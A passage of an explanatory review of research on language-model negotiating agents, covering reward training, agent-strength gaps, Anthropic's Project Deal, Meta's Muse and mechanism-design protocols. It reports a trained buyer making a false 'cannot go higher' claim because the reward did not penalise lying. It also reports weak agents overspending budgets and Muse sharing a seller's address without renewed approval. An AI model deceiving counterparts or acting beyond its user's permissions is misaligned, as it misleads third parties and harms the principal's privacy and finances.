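Where a deal was possible, however, o3 bargained hard without closing fewer deals than the other models. It had the highest surplus share in both roles (47.2% as buyer and 77.0% as seller) and the highest deal rates (98.0% and 95.6%). As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than any other seller. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, took the smallest share (24.3%) and closed the fewest deals (86.4%). Its quick concessions thus did not help the two sides reach agreement, although a correlation across five models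 is weak evidence about why.

### Imitation against reward

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the supervised stage, the models learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiating with itself. In the reinforcement-learning stage they bargained against GPT-4.1. The two stages worked against each other, as the results for the larger model selling to GPT-4.1 show:

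| Stage | Deal rate | Seller's share in completed deals | Seller's gain per 100 of surplus | Joint gain per 100 of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38 | 97 |
| After imitation | 49.3% | between 51% and 68% | at most 34 | 49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40 | 99 |

The gains are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the deal rate by the average share. The share after imitation is a range across the fine-tuned sellers' price levels. Imitation taught the model to hold out for good terms but not when to stop. Even at the top of the range, it left the seller's principal worse off than before and cut the joint gain in half.

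Imitation had a very different effect on the smaller model as a buyer. Its deal rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 53.5% to 69.8%, and its share rose from 22.4% to 40.8%. Its gain rose from about 12 to 28 per 100 of surplus, while GPT-4.1's gain stayed at about 41. The whole improvement came from deals that had previously failed, so a weak agent can evidently learn to win a larger share without reducing the other side's gain.

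Reinforcement learning reversed most of what the model had learned from imitation. Of a possible 2.5 reward points, up to 1.5 were for well-formed commands and consistent offers, and up to 1 was for the share of the surplus. Walking away and accepting a loss both earned no surplus reward, so the model had a reason to close deals but no direct reason to refuse bad ones. As a seller against o3-mini, the smaller model accepted losses in 4% of impossible cases before training, 0.25% after imitation, and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for loss-making deals.

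### A buyer rewarded for its own surplus

Liu, Chen and colleagues include a penalty of this kind in their reward. Their buyer, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, received its share of the surplus if it made a deal, zero if it made no deal, and −1 if it offered more than its budget or broke the format. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training, and a program stopped it from accepting less than its cost. The buyer therefore could not profit from confused sellers, which had inflated some results in Xia and colleagues' test.

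The buyer's strategy changed in stages during training. Over the first 12 rounds, it learned to open with much lower offers. Between rounds 12 and 20, its offers were so low that many negotiations failed. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and more negotiations ended in deals. From round 30 it lowered its offers again but kept sellers talking for longer, and about 90% of negotiations ended in a deal. The middle stages show how a payoff reward partly protects the joint gain, because the agent stopped holding out so hard once it was losing too many deals.

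The next table estimates what happened to the sellers. Each figure is a share of the available surplus, out of 100.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | Qwen3-30B, untrained | 18 | 56 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 40 | 52 | 92 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | Qwen3-30B, trained | 77 | 15 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 18 | 73 | 91 |
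| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Qwen3-30B, trained | 41 | 34 | 75 |

The last two rows are less certain because the published surplus shares and deal rates for that seller aren't quite consistent. Both rows use the average reward as the buyer's gain.

Training the buyer raised the joint gain from 73 to 92. But GPT-5.4 reached 92 against the same seller without any bargaining training, and left the seller more than three times as much. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer gained 23 more than GPT-5.4 did as the buyer, but the seller gained 39 less. Failed deals made the joint gain 16 lower, even though the buyer's gain more than doubled. This supports the claim that one side's gain and the joint gain do not reliably rise together.

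Liu and colleagues attribute the late gains to "advanced persuasion", which one published example suggests can include false statements. The buyer had $56 to spend on a beauty product with a list price of $70. It offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said that it could go no higher. The seller accepted, though the buyer could have paid $26 more. The reward did not penalise false statements. The trained buyer was also better than any other model at resisting a seller that pleaded desperately for more money, taking 70% of the surplus compared with 42% for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues treat other models' concessions to such sellers as a bias, which they call "artificial empathy". But if the seller really is desperate, a principal might want the agent to make those concessions.

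### Rewards for joint gains and binding commitments

Liu and colleagues' program has access to the buyer's budget and the seller's cost, so the same setup could reward the joint gain instead. In the earlier example of four attempts, the joint gains were 0, 20, 20 and 20. Training on these would discourage only the failed attempt. Like any joint score, it would treat prices of 55, 50 and 45 alike.

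Another approach keeps each agent selfish and changes what it can promise. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, present their method as a response to the 2020 agenda's call for work on commitment. Each round has three steps:

1. Every agent announces what it proposes to do.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
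3. If all of them commit, the environment makes them carry out the plan. If anyone declines, all of them act freely.

The method was tested on the two-player prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets −1. If both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting, for a combined −4. Agents with the commitment step learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, for a combined −2, even though each was maximising only its own reward. When the other player proposed to defect, they declined to commit to cooperating and defected as well, so the method did not make them easy to exploit.

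For comparison, the researchers also trained a mediator to maximise the sum of the players' rewards and let the players choose whether to follow it. One version ranked second to the commitment method. Another version, which also had to make its advice worth following for each player, did not settle on either outcome.

These agents were small programs that choose among a few actions, not language models. Commitment also solves a different problem from the one in most negotiation benchmarks. It helps when both sides would gain from an agreement but cannot trust each other to keep it. In the 40/60 sale, an accepted offer is already binding, and the dispute is over the price. A deal at 41 would pass the commitment step as easily as a deal at 50, since both leave each party better off than no deal. Commitment would be more useful in a supply contract, where one side might deliver late or pay late.

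### Would better models bargain better anyway?

Developers can object that this training matters little because general progress already makes models better negotiators. Some evidence supports this. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4 to negotiate as sellers over contracts with seven to ten issues. The reward was the seller's own payoff, scaled from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal. Badly formatted or very long negotiations lowered the reward slightly. All the sellers then faced the same 1,152 negotiations with two buyers they had not met in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

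| Parameters | Untrained score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 12 billion | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 31 billion | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The trained scores are for the better of two learning rates tried at every size. Larger models bargained better both before and after training. Tabacof and Joglekar caution that the two smaller models have a different design from the two larger ones, so size may not be the only cause of the gap.

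But the objection is only partly right, because general ability doesn't take a model as far as training does. The untrained 12-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did when they played the seller (0.53 against 0.52 and 0.50), although both are far more capable in general. With training, the 4.5-billion-parameter model also matched them, and it can run on a single 48 GB graphics card. In Liu and colleagues' test, a trained 30-billion-parameter model buying from GPT-5.4 earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as the buyer. Oh and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and its score in BargainArena, where GPT-3.5 finished slightly ahead of GPT-4o. Once they added feedback, the stronger models generally did better.

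Some of what agents learn in training works mainly against the opponents they trained with, which makes their gains look larger than they are. Tabacof and Joglekar trained against two OpenAI models. At a very high learning rate, their smallest seller improved mostly against the OpenAI buyer and much less against Claude. Nine in ten of its messages also leaked fragments of code that the buyer could read. A benchmark with only one kind of counterpart would have counted this improvement as a gain in skill.

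Even if training adds a lot, developers may not need public benchmarks to train their agents. Tabacof and Joglekar, of the company lab Fin AI Research, generated their own contracts and payoffs with a program. A firm that negotiates with suppliers every day can compute its gains from its own records and use them as the reward. Public benchmarks probably make the most difference to small teams that lack such records and can download the products, the limits and a ready-made reward instead.

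## When one side has the better negotiator

A firm that trains its agent to maximize the firm's own gain expects to do better against counterparts whose agents lack that training. Dafoe and colleagues expected that if both sides became more skilled at coercion, the effects would cancel out. By the same reasoning, neither side should gain a larger share if both get better bargaining agents. The agents still cost money, though, and the reasoning assumes that both sides get them.

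### The upgrade game

Suppose a sale has a surplus of 20, and two ordinary agents split it evenly. Either principal can pay 3 for a better agent, which gets 75% of the surplus when it negotiates against an ordinary one. If both pay, the split returns to 50/50.

| | Seller keeps the ordinary agent | Seller upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer keeps the ordinary agent | Buyer 10, seller 10 | Buyer 5, seller 12 |
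| Buyer upgrades | Buyer 12, seller 5 | Buyer 7, seller 7 |

If the seller keeps the ordinary agent, the buyer gets 10 without an upgrade and 12 with one (15 minus the cost of 3). If the seller upgrades, those figures are 5 and 7. The buyer gains 2 by upgrading in either case, and so does the seller. Both therefore upgrade and get 7 each, although they would have had 10 each if neither had. Their advantages cancel out, as the agenda predicts, but together they have spent 6 of their 20 on agents.

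This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding promise not to upgrade would solve it. Such a promise is hard to enforce because neither side can see which model the other's agent runs on.

The waste depends on the price of the upgrade. A better agent is worth buying as long as it costs less than 5, the amount of surplus it moves. At a cost of 0.10, both sides would still upgrade, but each would end up with 9.90, which would worry few people. A principal may also pay for a better model to write code or answer email, and then use it to haggle at no extra cost.

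The better agent might also enlarge the surplus, perhaps by spotting a delivery term that suits both sides. If each upgrade adds g to the surplus, two principals who both upgrade get 7 + g each. They do better than they would with ordinary agents only if g is more than 3, the cost of an upgrade.

The game also assumes that both sides face the same cost per sale, which is often false. Suppose a better agent costs 3,000 to train and nothing to run. A retailer that uses it for 1,000 purchases pays 3 for each, as in the table. A supplier that makes 20 sales a year would pay 150 per sale to gain 5. So only the retailer upgrades, and it gets 12 from each sale while the supplier gets 5. The agent pays for itself only after 600 sales, which gives the side that negotiates more often a lasting advantage.

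### Strong and weak agents in simulated shopping

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how much a weaker agent costs the party it represents. Each of nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each pairing negotiated the prices of 50 products, drawn from electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both agents saw the real retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Negotiations could last up to 30 rounds.

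To measure the gap, the researchers paired DeepSeek-R1, as the strong agent, with three weaker models. They compared the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in all seven pairings.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Change in average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
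| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The last column shows falls in price, though Zhu and colleagues describe them as lost profit for the seller. The seller's cost stays the same, so profit falls by a much larger proportion. In the 40/60 sale, a price 14% below 50 is about 43, which cuts the seller's gain from 10 to 3. A price 2% above 50 is 51, which cuts the buyer's gain only from 10 to 9. Real margins differ from these, but total profits in the full experiment also varied far more than prices. As a seller, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

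Homes dominate the price column, since the average price was about $1.4 million. The discounts show the same pattern without this problem, because they are averages of percentages.

The seller's agent affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers whose small on-device models face merchants with large cloud models. Their figures suggest that having the weaker agent would hurt a small supplier selling to a large company more than it would hurt those shoppers.

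The imbalance between the roles is also a problem for the claim that equal upgrades cancel out. If the effects in the table add up, two GPT-3.5 agents would settle at a discount of roughly 14%, whereas two DeepSeek-R1 agents settled at 6%. Upgrading both sides would then move the price in the seller's favour. The gains cancel only if skill helps buyers and sellers about equally, which it did not in this experiment.

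Some weak agents also ignored their instructions. Qwen2.5 7B went over its budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. The rates for GPT-3.5 were 6.3% and 5.8%, while GPT-4o-mini overspent in only 0.4% of cases. Overspending happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so it affected the users with the least money.

Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and the average discount was nearly 9 points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest. Several models paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had persuaded them to reveal their budget. A user who gives an agent a high spending limit may therefore weaken its bargaining position.

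The 39 shared deals leave out every sale that one of the pairings lost. Across the whole experiment, the weakest sellers closed more deals than average, at thin margins. o3, the best buyer overall, was also very good at holding its price as a seller, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget. It was right to refuse some deals, because two of the five budgets left no room for a profitable sale, but a less stubborn agent might have closed the others.

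### A market in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with real people and their own possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents acting for the employees then advertised the goods in the office chat system and haggled over them, and no human approved the deals.

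The company ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, and nobody knew which one until the end. Agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

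Models were assigned at random, so the results are better evidence of differences between the models than if people had chosen their own agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the average price was about $20. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

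These estimates support the claim that gains in negotiating skill cancel out when both sides improve equally. If both switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's upgrade raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, for a net increase of 23 cents. If only one side switches, the price moves by about an eighth. Unlike in the shopping experiment, skill affected the price about equally in either role.

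Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the estimated gap for the same item, so the two groups of buyers probably bought different kinds of goods.

Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. More deals should mean more joint gain, unless Opus agents were just reaching willing buyers before Haiku agents did, and the totals point towards that explanation. Agents made 782 deals across the four runs, 186 of them in the real run, which used only Opus. The other three runs averaged about 199, and two of them included Haiku agents. A single all-Opus run is a weak basis for comparison, but nothing here suggests that weaker agents reduced the number of deals.

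Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect mostly disappeared once Anthropic accounted for that. Aggressive buyers paid no less. If tougher prompts worked as well as better models, people with weak agents could catch up for free by writing them. Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that users' prompting strategies do affect their agents' performance.

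#### Whether people noticed

After the market closed, Anthropic showed the participants their results from all four runs and asked them to rank the runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also rated the fairness of each deal on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku.

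People with the weaker agent therefore did not reliably notice their disadvantage. The survey is too small to rule out a mild preference for Opus, since at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer it for a statistically clear result. But the participants could compare several outcomes, while someone who uses one agent for one purchase sees a single price and has even less chance of spotting a bad deal.

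This makes an uneven split more stable than the upgrade game suggests. In the game, the principal getting 5 knows that an upgrade would bring 7, but a principal who thinks 5 is a fair price has no reason to look for a better agent.

The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, and some wanted their agents to be nice. One told Claude it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". The gap could be wider among strangers or firms. Prices also don't show whether a purchase was worth making. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the person already had.

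### Choosing whom to deal with

An agent can also cost its principal money by picking the wrong counterpart before any bargaining starts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers search among 300 restaurants or building contractors, message the ones they choose, receive proposals and pay.

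One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers set the value of an order at twice the average price of its items if the business meets every requirement, and at zero otherwise. If the plate costs $11 on average, the order is worth $22 to the customer, who gains $11 by paying the average price at a suitable restaurant. Paying the same price at a restaurant without live music loses the customer $11. Finding the right restaurant therefore matters much more than getting a dollar off.

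The score adds up the customers' gains and leaves out the businesses' profits, so a lower price raises it, as does a better match.

Bansal and colleagues ran each market on a single model, so the experiment compares whole markets and does not set strong agents against weak ones. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum. Results were worse when agents had to write their own searches. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, did poorly either way. It sometimes stopped before paying, criticised its own wrong actions while still carrying them out, or placed too many orders.

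When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a good offer.

An agent with this habit never learns what another business would have offered, so it gives up its outside option. The habit also gives businesses a reason to buy faster agents. A restaurant that pays for one takes customers from its rivals, but if all the restaurants pay, they split the customers as before and have each spent the money.

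### The purchasing agents of 2026

Companies began selling agents like these to the public in 2026. Meta launched Muse in September. The company's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a personal agent that works across a person's apps, with as much access as that person allows. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that it also negotiates for its user.

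OpenAI's equivalents, Dots, look for savings. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The agent checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, requests a refund, which takes attention more than haggling. Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reports that Dots have also been able to complete purchases since November, at first only for a limited number of American subscribers.

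Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, said Muse had negotiated the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, accepted a lowball price and sent the buyer to his building. Meta replied that Muse usually asks for permission. Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the company was investigating.

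EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* later traced the problem to a standing setting that let Muse answer buyers' messages. Robb had expected Muse to ask for approval again before anyone visited. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. This is one user's account of one sale, so it doesn't show what prices Muse usually gets.

If most people use one of a few such agents, two individuals trading with each other will often have equally skilled representatives, and the claim that their advantages cancel out will hold fairly well. It is less likely to hold between a shopper and a company that has trained its own agent on thousands of past sales. OpenAI offers Dots on its paid plans, so some of the gap may also depend on who pays for a subscription.

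### What bargaining skill protects

None of this is an argument for agents that cannot bargain, because the skill that lets a strong party take more can also protect a weak one. In the upgrade game, the principal who keeps the ordinary agent while the other side upgrades gets 5, and a better agent would restore the even split. The supplier with 20 sales a year cannot afford to train a better agent alone, but if 200 such suppliers shared the cost of 3,000 through a trade association, each would pay 0.75 per sale and keep 9.25 of its 10.

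The ability to hold firm also matters between agents that both want to cooperate, as Stastny and colleagues showed in a simple repeated game. Two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. The utilitarian rule favours B because the total is larger, and the egalitarian rule favours S because the worse-off agent gets more. Agents that had learned different rules failed to coordinate, though each was following a reasonable idea of fairness.

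Stastny and colleagues then built agents that each had a list of fair rules to choose from. When such an agent sees its counterpart following a different fair rule, it picks again from its list. It punishes the counterpart only for behaviour it identifies as defection, not for disagreeing about fairness. Two of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

The table below shows the payoffs per round. The last cell is an estimate that assumes two flexible agents settle on each outcome half the time.

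| | Second agent insists on S | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| First agent insists on B | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| First agent accepts either | 2 and 2 | about 3 and 1.5 |

The agents avoid failure as long as one of them is flexible. But the best reply to a flexible agent is to insist, which earns the first agent 4 instead of 3, or the second agent 2 instead of 1.5. The best reply to an insistent agent is to give way. This is the game of Chicken that Clifton used to describe commitment races. Stastny and colleagues conclude that an agent can make its cooperation more robust only by becoming easier to exploit, a tradeoff they call fundamental.

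An agent that always accommodates reaches agreement with everyone but rewards whoever refuses to compromise, so it is not an ideal cooperator. Stastny and colleagues suggest a limit on what an agent should accommodate. If one outcome gives the two sides payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other gives them 1 and 11, no impartial rule would pick the second, because the sum, minimum and product of its payoffs are all lower. An agent could reasonably refuse a counterpart that insists on the second outcome.

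That test works less well in a sale over a single price. The utilitarian rule allows a price of 41, so a greedy buyer could defend it as consistent with at least one fair rule. The agents in these experiments were also small programs that knew each other's payoffs exactly. A negotiator that has to guess what its counterpart values cannot easily tell a different idea of fairness from greed.

### Protocols that leave less to haggle over

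Another response is to choose rules under which bargaining skill gives no advantage. A well-known example from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out such rules, is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In August 2026, Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether language models behave in this auction as the theory predicts.

Their auction had three bidders, who valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. If all three bid honestly, the third wins, pays 65 and gains 25. Its own bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so it cannot gain by bidding below its value. A bid of 80 would win at the same price, and a bid of 60 would lose the item and the gain of 25. A bid above 90 changes the result only if the highest rival bid falls between 90 and that bid, and then the bidder wins at a loss. Bidding honestly is the best strategy whatever the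 others do, so nobody has a reason to pay 3 for a cleverer bidder.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran the auction 30 times with each of two small open models from Meta, and the right bidder won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

Those mistakes cost nothing because the runner-up's value was only 65. A bid of 75 would have lost the item to a rival bidding 85, and a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss of 5 against a rival bidding 95. The auction removes the reward for skill, but a weak agent still has to recognise that it should bid the principal's true value. A developer could avoid the problem by having a simple program submit that value.

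The auction also needs competition. If the seller values the item at 40 and two buyers value it at 60 and 46, the winner pays 46, the second bid. The seller gains 6 and the winner gains 14. With only one buyer there is no second bid, so the seller has to set a minimum price. A minimum of 55 earns the seller 15 if the buyer values the item at 60 but loses the sale if the buyer values it at 50. The seller therefore again needs to judge the other side's limit.

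Albayaydh and Zhao tested fixed message formats and a checking program in two-party deals. Two agents divided two goods, and each agent valued a different good more. The program checked each message between the agents and rejected any that broke the rules, such as an offer made out of turn or one that handed out more of a good than there was. If an offer was worse for the sender than its previous one, the program let it through but attached a warning.

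With the fixed format, the agents always agreed. Without it, the measured agreement rates were 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 93.3% for Llama 4 Scout. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three Llama 3.1 8B transcripts counted as failures and found that the software had missed genuine agreements in two of them, so the model's true rate was about 97%. The format therefore had little effect on agreement.

The checker barely changed the average result, but it made results more consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, completed deals averaged 78% of the maximum gain with the checker and 76% without it, and the standard deviation fell from 15 points to 8. For Llama 4 Scout, the average was 83% with the checker and 84% without it, and the standard deviation fell from 6.6 points to 5.8. Consistency is useful to a principal with a weak agent because the principal's main risk is an occasional very bad deal.

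In a third test, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and only one of 24 attempts succeeded. Even if more attempts had succeeded, the test would not have shown what the format contributes, because every condition gave the agents the same strict instructions.

The study reports each model's results separately, so it doesn't show whether any of this narrows the gap between a strong agent and a weak one. The checker enforces procedure but doesn't restrict the split, so it would let a strong buyer push a weak seller down to 41. Still, such rules could spread quickly if they were part of a common standard. More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents with different owners. The protocol doesn't specify how agents should bargain, and Albayaydh and Zhao propose their rules as an extension to it.

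A fixed price that each side can only take or leave removes haggling. When both sides' values are spread evenly over the same range, it captures 75% of the possible gains, compared with about 84% for the best bargaining procedure. For every 20 of possible gain, that is 15 compared with 16.9. Haggling is therefore worthwhile only if the two sides together spend less than 1.9 on better negotiators, and in the upgrade game they spend 6.
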